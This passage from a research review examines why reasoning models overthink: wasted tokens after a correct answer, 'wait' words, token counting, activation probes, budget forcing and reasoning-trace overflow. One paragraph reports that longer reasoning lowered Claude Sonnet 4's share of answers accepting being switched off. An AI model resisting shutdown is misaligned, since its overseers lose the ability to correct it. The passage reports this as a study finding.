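On average, 64 percent of thinking tokens came after the reference point. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, declines became more common as traces grew longer. The share of wasted tokens was fairly separate from the loss of accuracy. MATH500 had the highest overthinking ratio, 78.8 percent, but lost only 1.8 points of accuracy, while GPQA had a ratio of 61.4 percent and lost 17.0 points. Even two traces from the same model on the same question differed in their ratios by 20 points on average.

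Both headline averages are probably too high, because the method takes the best of many noisy measurements and some points will look best by chance. Guan and colleagues show this by using fewer answers at each point. With 4 answers, the ratio is 74.7 percent and the degradation is 11.1 points. With 16, they are 64.3 percent and 9.0 points. The figures were still falling at 16, so more answers would probably lower them further.

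The degradation is also an unreliable measure of damage. It can't be negative, because it is measured from the point of highest accuracy. With no reasoning, the models got 37 percent of GPQA answers right, some of them presumably by guessing. When a trace then settles on a wrong option, accuracy falls to about zero and the method records a large decline, even though the model only replaced a guess with a wrong conclusion. This may explain much of the degradation measured on GPQA. Across all four groups of problems, reasoning to the end raised accuracy from 36 to 72 percent.

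### Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found this for models of different sizes and from different companies. But harder questions could cause both the length and the errors. Some long responses may also be wrong only because they reached the token limit before giving an answer. One model in *Medmarks* hit the 32,000-token limit in 13 percent of its responses.

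Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, separated these explanations better. They built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to hurt accuracy, and varied the reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they requested a number of thinking tokens in the prompt or, for OpenAI's models, chose an effort setting. In the natural version, they had the model answer each question five times without mentioning length, then compared accuracy from the shortest response to the longest.

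The simplest task gives a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. As its reasoning grew longer, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent with irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80 percent with irrelevant code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent with five mathematical distractions, but only in the natural version. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it rose in the controlled version with code.

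Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but a response may still be long because the model has already gone wrong. In the controlled version, the researchers caused the extra length themselves. Claude Opus 4's performance fell in both versions, which is good evidence that longer reasoning made it worse on this task. R1's much larger drop might only show that responses run longer when the model is confused.

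Gema and colleagues found related effects on two other tasks. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. This shift mostly disappeared when the model was given examples of students and their grades. In the other task, a set of 200 logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate when they naturally gave longer responses. The results were more mixed when the researchers controlled the length.

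In tests using statements about self-preservation, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

These results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, and found no decline on GSM8K and three other standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural comparison on four existing benchmarks. Without distracting material, longer responses were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, but more accurate on questions that require combining several facts and on customer-service tasks. With distracting material, they were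 less accurate on all four. The finding about distractions therefore extends beyond the invented counting questions, although this study can't show that length caused the errors.

Another retest is less convincing. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to hold two open models to reasoning lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens and 54.9 percent at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem.

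Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from right to wrong as the token limit increased, and these counts don't fit their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they counted 18 more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy, but their reported accuracy rises by 1.1 points. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study adds little evidence that longer reasoning does harm.

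### What counts as excess

Researchers don't agree on what overthinking is. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts with a definition based on output length. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) counts any reasoning that is unnecessarily long, redundant or overly complex, including repeated checks caused by low confidence. This second definition is difficult to apply because it requires some way of knowing how much reasoning was necessary.

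Every measure described so far depends on the answer key. A researcher who knows the correct answer can find the first correct solution, the shortest correct response, or the best place to cut a trace. A model in the middle of a problem doesn't have that information, so when QwQ-32B-Preview, for example, writes its first solution, it has no guarantee that the solution is right. Always stopping after the first solution would lose the correct answer when only a later solution was correct, as in up to 8 percent of the responses Chen and colleagues counted.

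Guan and colleagues' data show roughly how much of the apparent waste depends on hindsight. With full reasoning, average accuracy was 72.3 percent. It would rise to about 76 percent if someone who knew the results chose the best token limit for each question, and to about 81 percent if they chose the best stopping point for each trace. More than half of the possible gain therefore comes from stopping each trace at the right moment, and even the gain from per-question limits requires knowing the results in advance.

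Most of a reasoning model's checks confirm the answer it already had, and these look wasted in hindsight. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how likely an error was, how often a check catches one, and how serious an error would be. How often checks catch errors is easy to overlook. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning isn't itself the source of improvement. Extra computation works best when it explores different, relevant approaches and something can reliably judge between them. A model that can't distinguish a good objection from a bad one may well abandon a correct answer.

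These measures are still useful as an upper limit on what a better stopping rule could save. They are most convincing on easy questions such as 2+3, where an error is unlikely and the thirteenth solution has almost no chance of catching one.

The word has a different meaning in some research on agents. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models fixing real software problems and defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of acting and learning from the results. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each run from 0 to 10 by looking for three patterns: planning at length without doing much, issuing several actions without waiting for the results, and giving up without testing the solution. Only the first necessarily involves a lot of reasoning.

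OpenAI's o1 scored higher for overthinking at low effort than at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues put the difference at 35 percent, but the averages they report, 2.77 and 2.43, differ by 14 percent. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so the score was based on the model's actions, not on how much it reasoned. A model that reasons briefly and then quits without running a test can therefore get a high score.

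The measure seems to capture something useful about agents. At low effort, o1 solved 21.0 percent of the problems, but it solved 27.3 percent when the researchers ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This doesn't show whether a shorter trace would have been enough, so the result neither supports nor contradicts Chen and colleagues.

### Easy questions and newer models

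*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison on easy questions, covering 33 models. Half of the benchmark consists of hard problems that benefit from reasoning. The other half has 1,327 simple general questions from 72 fields and 133 easy mathematics problems. One question asks for the length in centimeters of a 1-meter steel rod. To ensure that the general questions were simple, the researchers kept only those that Llama-4-Maverick, a conventional model from Meta, answered correctly in all eight attempts.

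The score for the easy half gives less credit for a correct answer the more the model thinks. A correct answer earns 1 point with no thinking, 0.8 points with 200 thinking tokens, and no points with 1,000 or more. The results below include accuracy without thinking for models that let users turn thinking off.

| Model | Thinking tokens | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without thinking (%) | Adjusted score (%) |
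|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1 | – | 83.3 |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5 | – | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1,632 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 14.6 |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7 | – | 6.4 |

Every reasoning model used at least 100 thinking tokens per question, and most used more than 1,300. Features unrelated to difficulty also affected the length of the reasoning. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased it by about 42 tokens. Telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking by 23 percent on average with no loss of accuracy, so at least that much was unnecessary.

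Thinking seems to have helped a little on these questions, judging by the table in Aggarwal and colleagues' paper, although they say that models often think for hundreds of tokens without improving their performance. With thinking turned on, the two Qwen3 models made roughly half as many errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 made about a quarter as many. But Claude Sonnet 4 used about 37,000 thinking tokens for each additional correct answer, and Qwen3-8B used about 72,000. Using that many tokens isn't worthwhile for converting meters to centimeters, but it could be for a question about a drug dose.

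These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) recorded the average number of reasoning tokens that five model families used on moral questions at a light thinking setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 33, GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 3 Flash used 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 used 912 and Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639.

The settings aren't equivalent across companies, and a moral question has no shortest correct trace to compare with. Still, a model that averages 33 tokens has very little left to cut, so reasoning models no longer all overthink every kind of question. Qwen3.5 averages more tokens than the older Qwen3 models used on Aggarwal and colleagues' easy questions, but the questions are too different to tell whether the family has become more verbose.

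## Why models keep reasoning after they could answer

To explain overthinking, researchers have to explain why the end-of-thinking delimiter comes late. They have looked for the cause in the model's poor ability to track how much it has written, the way software picks each token, words such as "wait" that set off another check, and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The rewards and caps used in training also matter because they shape the habits that all these experiments measure.

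Some of the evidence is only correlational. Wrong answers may contain the word "wait" more often even if the word doesn't cause the errors. Interventions are more convincing. Researchers supply a token count, block a word or alter the activations, then check whether the length of the reasoning changes. A change shows that the factor can affect length, but not that it normally determines it.

### Keeping count of tokens

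Muennighoff and colleagues attributed their model's failure to keep to its token budgets to an inability to count tokens. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* They collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. The estimates were further off for longer summaries.

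Llama estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts. It also kept to word targets much better, missing them by an average of 33 words, compared with 109 tokens for token targets. This suggests that Llama may miss token targets because it estimates token counts poorly, but a model could be bad at both tasks for some other reason. To test this, the researchers used software that paused the model at the ends of sentences and inserted the number of tokens used so far. The prompt had explained these counts in advance.

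| Model | Average miss (tokens) | Average miss with counter | Within 10 tokens of target (%) | Within 10 tokens with counter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 | 61 | 11.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 23 | 15.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 | 34 | 5.9 | 41.3 |

For the two larger models, this is good causal evidence that the lack of a count was a large part of the problem. The evidence is less clear for Qwen3-4B, which landed close to the target more often but had a slightly larger average miss, so some of its summaries must have missed by more than before. A model also has to act on the count, which s1 failed to do with its own countdown. *BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a method that inserts special tokens marking the remaining budget and then trains the model in two stages to act on them.

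These summaries were a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose, but traces often run to thousands. At longer lengths, *Context Language Models* found that models' estimates of their prompts' length were often one of the same few values, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. The researchers suspect that the models saw these counts in training. GPT-5.4's estimates were the closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark that covers both counting tokens and writing to a set length, reports that average accuracy on both dropped sharply as the length grew. One model's accuracy held up at lengths of up to 250 words or tokens, so the weakness probably isn't inherent to language models.

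Poor counting of tokens can explain why a model exceeds its budget, but not why models overthink in general. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 2+3 thirteen times even with no token limit.

### A stopping point that sampling may hide

At each position, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the delimiter that ends the reasoning has a 20 percent probability at a sensible stopping point, the model will keep reasoning four times out of five. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), from Beihang University and ByteDance, argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that ordinary sampling hides good stopping points that models already favor.

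They start with a measure of how early the answer appears:

ratio of the first correct step = (number of the step where the correct answer first appears) / (total number of steps)

The ratio is the number of steps up to the answer's first appearance divided by the total number of steps, so an answer that first appears in step 10 of 40 gives 0.25. In their example, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. The ratio was below 1 in more than half of the correct responses that three models gave on MATH500, and Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better than a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The measure resembles Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency, but it counts steps instead of tokens. Because steps end at line breaks, "more than half" includes responses that continued for only one line after the answer.

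The main evidence comes from a search procedure. Instead of writing one trace, the model develops four in parallel. At each position, the software considers the eight likeliest next tokens for each trace and keeps the four best continuations. "Best" means the highest average log-probability per token over the whole trace:

score = (1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

Here k is the number of tokens so far and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. The search ends when the delimiter appears among the eight candidates or, under a stricter rule, among the top four. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran a version that scores each continuation only by the probability of its newest token. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 MATH500 problems, with a limit of about 10,000 tokens.

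| Method | Delimiter must rank in | Accuracy (%) | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 84 | 3,126 |
| Search by newest token | top 8 | 79 | 1,712 |
| Search by newest token | top 4 | 89 | 2,176 |
| Search by whole trace | top 8 | 92 | 2,213 |
| Search by whole trace | top 4 | 91 | 2,212 |

With the whole-trace search, the model did 29 percent less thinking and solved eight more problems. Tightening the stopping rule hardly affected the search, because the delimiter was already near the top of the list when it appeared. As Huang and colleagues widened the search, the delimiter consistently ranked first, which they take as a sign that the model is confident about ending there.

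A reader might fairly object that the result is interesting but isn't enough evidence to say a model "knows when to stop."

The search finds short traces that end with high confidence. It doesn't show that, partway through a long trace, the model gives stopping a high probability but continues because sampling happens to pick another token.

Other details weaken the claim. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 91.6 percent on the full MATH500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so some of the eight-problem gap may come from ordinary traces that were cut off at 10,000. Under the stricter stopping rule, the two kinds of search differ by only two problems. Standard beam search, which also keeps several probable traces but can discard one that has finished, didn't shorten the traces. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 4,655 tokens, compared with 4,526 for ordinary sampling and 2,946 for the new search. Much of the saving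 therefore seems to come from accepting an ending as soon as it becomes likely.

Huang and colleagues turned the search into a practical method called SAGE, which extends traces by whole steps instead of single tokens. They then used it in reinforcement learning, generating two of the eight responses in each group with SAGE and the other six with ordinary sampling. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, models trained this way scored 2.1 percent higher on average with 44.1 percent fewer tokens.

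Those figures compare the trained models with the originals, but the same training without SAGE also shortened responses. On MATH500, ordinary GRPO cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses from 3,871 tokens to 3,219 and raised accuracy from 91.6 to 92.0 percent. Training with SAGE cut them to 2,141 tokens and raised accuracy to 93.0 percent. But in one version of the training, Qwen3-8B halved the length of its responses on AIME 2025 and its accuracy slipped from 67.3 to 66.0 percent. The training results show that models can learn to write shorter traces from their own examples, which is useful whether or not they already had a hidden stopping signal.

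### Words that start another check

Long traces are full of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce a new round of checking. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these words "thinking tokens", a narrower use of the term than this report's. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, they counted an average of 106 per response in 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Incorrect responses had twice as many as correct ones, though this is only a correlation.

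The researchers then lowered the probability of eight such expressions, including "wait", "alternatively", "however" and "but", while the model worked through MATH500. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy stayed nearly the same at every level of difficulty. So these words cause some of the length, and most of the checking they introduced made no difference to accuracy.

The checking may still have caught some errors. The share of failures that Ding and colleagues attributed to excessive checking or running out of room fell from 86 to 37 percent. If accuracy hardly changed, neither did the total number of failures, so other kinds of error must have become more common. Checking might have corrected some of those.

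Writing "wait" also makes a model more likely to write it again. When Ding and colleagues inserted a "wait" into 100 responses that contained none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. This effect is causal, but the starting probability was presumably tiny, so the increased probability may still have been small. The effect would matter more in a trace where the model is already likely to check its work.

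Blocking every "wait" is probably cruder than necessary. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that checks that merely confirm what the model has already written tend to open with lower-probability words than other checks do. Suppressing "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold of up to about 0.3 shortened the output and maintained performance. When this removed a useful "wait", the model could still start the check with another word, so "wait" is more a common way to start a check than the reason for it.

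The tendency to keep reasoning shows up in a model's activations. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) averaged the activations of several distilled reasoning models over passages where the models backtracked or expressed uncertainty, and derived a vector for each behavior. Adding a behavior's vector during generation increased that behavior, and subtracting it reduced it.

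Training may preserve the tendency to keep reasoning because it helps models learn. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research in which checks rarely changed the final answer, yet training on traces that contained checks made models' first attempts more accurate. A model could therefore keep a habit that helped it during training but now mostly adds tokens.

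### Length estimates in activations

Before a model writes the first word of its trace, its activations contain information about how long the trace will be. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded activations at the marker that opens the trace. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the number of thinking tokens. On held-out problems from MATH, a large set of competition problems, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84 in one model and above 0.8 across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

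Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. But the activations they probed may only represent how hard the question looks. Harder questions get longer traces, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict length fairly well.

Intervening on the model's activations gave stronger evidence. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from those for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew longer with difficulty. Subtracting a small multiple of their average from the activations during generation shortened the trace but left the final answer about as long as before. It also raised the score of the end-of-thinking delimiter, making that token more likely, while adding the average vector lowered the score. A plausible explanation is that the harder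 a question looks, the less likely the model is to end its trace at any given point, which makes the trace longer.

Shortening the reasoning generally lowered accuracy, and lengthening it moderately sometimes raised accuracy, as when R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 50.4 to 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. But on the easiest MATH500 problems and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, steering removed many thinking tokens without harming performance, so the models had apparently set their reasoning length too high for those questions. Most of the models tested were built on Qwen, so other models may not have the same mechanism.

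*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered activations toward or away from the region associated with ending reasoning. Moderate steering changed the length of the reasoning fairly smoothly, and at low strengths accuracy changed by only about 1 percent. At high strengths the traces still grew, but the extra text was no longer meaningful reasoning.

The estimate also changes as the model writes. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained at each position in a response. They used ordinary chat models and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and included controls that the study of reasoning models lacked. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A probe applied at the end of the prompt cut this to 42.3, and a formula using only the prompt's length and wording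 achieved about half of that reduction. Some of what looks like planning can therefore be predicted from simple features of the question. Some of the variation in length can't be predicted from the prompt at all, since ten responses to the same prompt differed from one another by about 35 tokens on average.

A probe that read the activations during the response predicted the remaining length better than counting down from the first estimate did in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 at matched positions elsewhere. The activations may encode that more work is coming, or the probe may just have learned that "Wait" precedes longer text. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these explanations.

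They also steered Llama along the probe's direction, which changed its average response length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. They did not try random directions for comparison or measure accuracy. More importantly, they note that steering a model with an estimate doesn't prove that the model uses that estimate without steering. The same caution applies to the "thinking progress vector" described in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). This vector indicates how far a model is through its reasoning trace and can also be used to change the trace's length.

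None of these probes decodes the number of tokens already written. A model could represent that it is halfway through its reasoning, or near the end, without representing whether it has used 800 tokens or 3,000.

### Signals that an answer is correct

Activations also contain information about whether an answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to judge the intermediate answers in a model's trace. The probe was accurate and well calibrated, meaning answers it rated 80 percent likely to be correct were correct about 80 percent of the time. It could predict correctness before the model had finished stating the answer.

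The researchers then let the probe decide when to end the reasoning, which saved 24 percent of tokens with no loss of performance. The probe needs an answer key only for training, so this figure doesn't rely on the hindsight that inflates most measures of overthinking. It is well below the 64 percent of thinking tokens that Guan and colleagues found after the best stopping point, although the studies aren't directly comparable.

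Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information. It would be safer to say that models fail to use it fully, because Hu and colleagues cite work in which the same kind of information was closely related to when models checked their answers, so it may already affect their behavior. The early exits do show that the activations held enough information for the models to stop sooner, and that the models kept reasoning.

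### Which causes would defeat a stated budget

Even if a model gives full weight to an instruction to think for at most 1,000 tokens, poor counting would make it miss the limit, and the error would grow with the limit. Poor counting is the best-supported explanation for why models fail despite an effort to comply, and the natural remedy is to insert a token count into the reasoning.

But inaccurate counting can't have been the only problem for the s1 model and DeepSeek-R1. A model that misjudged length by a third, or even half, would still write far less with a budget of 1,000 tokens than with one of 16,000, and these two models did not.

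The budget could have made so little difference because the question sets the length of the reasoning. If apparent difficulty keeps the delimiter unlikely until the model has done its usual amount of work, the budget has to change or override that effect. This would fit the drift toward a problem-dependent length that Verma observed. Researchers could test the explanation by running Sheng and colleagues' probe on the same question with several different budgets in the prompt. If the predicted length stayed the same, the instruction would not be affecting the mechanism that sets it. If the predicted length fell but the trace got no shorter, the cause would lie later in the process.

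Random sampling and "wait" would cause failures that are more scattered. A model could count correctly and be ready to finish, then draw "wait" instead of the delimiter and begin another check. A model can keep reliably to a maximum only if the delimiter becomes almost certain as the limit approaches, so a mild preference for stopping isn't enough.

A model can obey a budget without the unused correctness signal, because obeying only requires stopping at the limit, whether or not the answer is right. Using the signal would let the model finish many easy problems under budget, but it would give the model no reason to stop on a hard problem it hasn't yet answered correctly.

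## Budget forcing and other limits imposed during generation

On hard problems, some traces never reach the end-of-thinking delimiter. If the software caps total output, the reasoning then uses the whole allowance and the user gets no answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* names this failure reasoning-trace overflow and measures how often it happens when small open models write programs. Programming puts extra strain on an allowance shared by the reasoning and the answer, because a harder task can require more of both.

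The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of tasks, ranging from short functions to competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 output tokens per task. A response counted as an overflow if it hit that limit without closing its trace. Overflow was rare on short functions, although OpenReason-7B, a general reasoning model from Nvidia, overflowed on 27.7 percent of them. It was common on competition problems, and in several combinations of model and task set it affected more than half of the responses. Several models also overflowed often on a set that only required naming an input that would make a short function return a given value, so long programs weren't the only reason for overflow. Among the three Qwen3 models, overflow fell sharply as size increased.

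In 94 percent of overflows, the trace was stuck in a loop, repeating the same passage. The detector counted a loop only if the repetition ran for at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles, so the true share may be higher. OLMo3-7B, from the research institute Ai2, was an exception at 62 percent. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer, 99 percent contained no loop. So in most overflows, a larger budget would probably have produced more repetition rather than an answer. The exact rates may differ in ordinary use, because the software always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling, and the researchers acknowledge that this can affect looping.

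The first attempts to prevent overflow used prompts. Asking Qwen3-8B to consider only key points, such as inputs and edge cases, cut its overflow rate from 21.4 to 3.6 percent with similar accuracy. But that instruction and a plain request for brevity each lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, though it had hardly overflowed before. Two other models still overflowed on more than a third of tasks with their best prompt, and every prompt made OpenReason-7B worse. Stating a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect except on OLMo3-7B, where the share of traces over that budget fell from 36 to 22 percent.

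Using software to end the reasoning trace worked more reliably. With the best cutoff for each model, CodeReason-7B, an Nvidia programming model, gained almost 20 points of accuracy, and three others also beat their usual scores. The two larger Qwen3 models matched or slightly exceeded theirs, while OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. An overflowed response is always wrong, so forcing an answer there can only help. Turning reasoning off also guarantees an answer, but it would have lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on one set of competition problems and 30 on the other.

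These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose each model's best cutoff after seeing the results. No single cutoff suited every task. On competition problems, several models kept improving up to the larger cutoffs, while on questions about short functions, the Qwen3 models got most of the benefit from the first few thousand tokens.

Cutoffs greatly reduced token use for models that overflowed often. Llama-R1-8B, a small model distilled from R1, averaged about 15,000 output tokens without a cutoff and 7,900 with its best one. The number of tokens it used per correct answer fell from roughly 300,000 to 61,000. Dividing 15,000 tokens by the model's 29 percent accuracy gives only about 52,000 per correct answer, but the reported figures average the ratio over the six sets of tasks, so a set on which the model solved almost nothing can dominate the result.

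### How budget forcing works

These cutoffs are a form of budget forcing, the method that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with s1. To impose a maximum, the software follows four steps:

1. It starts a counter when the trace opens and adds one for each token the model writes.
2. If the model writes the end-of-thinking delimiter before the counter reaches the limit, the software does nothing and the model answers as usual.
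3. If the counter reaches the limit first, the software adds the delimiter itself, followed by the words "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues from that point and gives the best answer it can.

To impose a minimum, the software blocks the delimiter whenever the model is about to write it. It can add "Wait" to the trace instead, and the model continues from there. In one example, the s1 model was asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It counted two and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

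Prolonging the reasoning in this way raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems, which is too small a difference to establish an improvement. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two models trained on different datasets, whose scores on the same test differed by one problem, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. Accuracy had leveled off by the sixth time the software blocked the delimiter, and they warn that blocking it too often can send the model into a loop.

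The choice of word mattered little on AIME. When the software blocked the delimiter twice, the model solved 16 problems with "Wait" added and 15 with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing added. On the 198 questions of GPQA, adding any of the three words raised accuracy from 57.6 to 59.6 percent, while blocking the delimiter without adding a word lowered it to 55.1 percent.

Part of the benefit on GPQA came from capping the model's thinking. Accuracy was 56.6 percent with no intervention and 57.6 percent with a cap of about 30,000 thinking tokens, which let the model give a best guess when it was stuck in a loop. The same remedy for overflow later helped the programming models.

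Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to meet a token limit without altering the trace, by generating whole responses until one was short enough. Getting each response under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts, so the method doesn't save computation. Accuracy was lower at looser limits. Their explanation is that in short traces the model tends to have been on the right track from the start, whereas long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, the method selects attempts that were already going well, and its results don't show that cutting a long trace short would improve the answer.

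### Later tests of repeated "Wait"

Two larger tests found that added "Waits" often do harm. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tried the method on three models distilled from R1. Each time a model finished early, the software cut off the response, added "Wait" and had the model continue, up to 20 times or until it had used 32,000 tokens. The accuracies below are averages over 128 responses per question, so they are much steadier than results from a single run.

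| Model | Reasoning | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | usual | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | with "Wait" | 24.6 | 19.9 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | usual | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | with "Wait" | 50.1 | 35.1 | 47.8 | 36.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | usual | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
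| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | with "Wait" | 70.2 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 51.9 |

On AIME 2024, the smallest model's average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens as the software forced more continuations, and its accuracy fell steadily. In one geometry problem, the model reached the correct answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens and kept it through two forced continuations. In the next continuation, it reopened a part of the problem it had already settled and ended with 15.

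Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't work for models distilled from R1. The two smaller models did lose accuracy on all four tests, but the largest gained slightly on three of them. Another round of checking helps only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils. Larger models may be better at telling real errors from imagined ones. That would also fit the small gain for s1, a 32-billion-parameter model, but three sizes from one family are too few to confirm this.

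Even the smaller models could benefit from more reasoning when the software extended it differently. *The Markovian Thinker* proposes Delethink, a method in which the software clears the trace at regular intervals, keeping little more than the question and the most recent stretch of reasoning, and the model continues from there. On AIME 2024, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 29.3 to 37.2 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 54.4 to 64.1 percent.

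In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy rose and then fell as three small R1 models reasoned for longer on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980. The rise is weak evidence that adding "Wait" helps, because the researchers produced the points below each model's usual length by capping its reasoning. Some of the rise therefore shows only that cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy. The fall is better evidence about the effect of "Wait", since the long traces came from adding it repeatedly.

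To explain the pattern, Ghosal and colleagues suggest that "Wait" makes a model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. In their simplified model, the answers form a bell curve around the model's typical answer, and the reward forms another around the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centers and s² is the sum of the two variances, then

expected reward = (1/√(2πs²)) × exp(−d²/(2s²))

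When the typical answer is far from the best one, at a distance d, more variation at first makes answers near the best more likely. The reward peaks when the variance, s², equals d², and then falls. When the typical answer is already right, d is zero and any added variation lowers the reward.

The researchers sampled several answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied on GSM8K and MATH500. This is consistent with their account, but answers would also become more varied if "Wait" led the model to abandon correct ones for some other reason. The bell curves are also only an analogy, because a nearly correct answer to a mathematics problem gets no credit.

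They propose spending the same number of tokens on several independent traces and taking the most common answer. At best, this beat one prolonged trace by about 20 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues had found voting inferior to budget forcing, but they took their votes from the model before its reasoning training, so their comparison mixed the effect of the training with that of the method.

### What an early cut costs

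A cap that is too low can be worse than no reasoning at all. *The Coupling Tax* gives these results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where the limit in the first three rows covers the reasoning and the answer together:

| Setting | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking, limit of 256 | 87.0 | 147 |
| Thinking, limit of 256 | 18.0 | 255 |
| Thinking, limit of 512 | 56.0 | 460 |
| 256 tokens of thinking, then up to 256 for a separate answer | 67.6 | 263 |

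With twice the allowance, the model was still 31 points less accurate with thinking than without it. The paper accounts for scores like this by separating the traces that finish from those that the limit cuts off:

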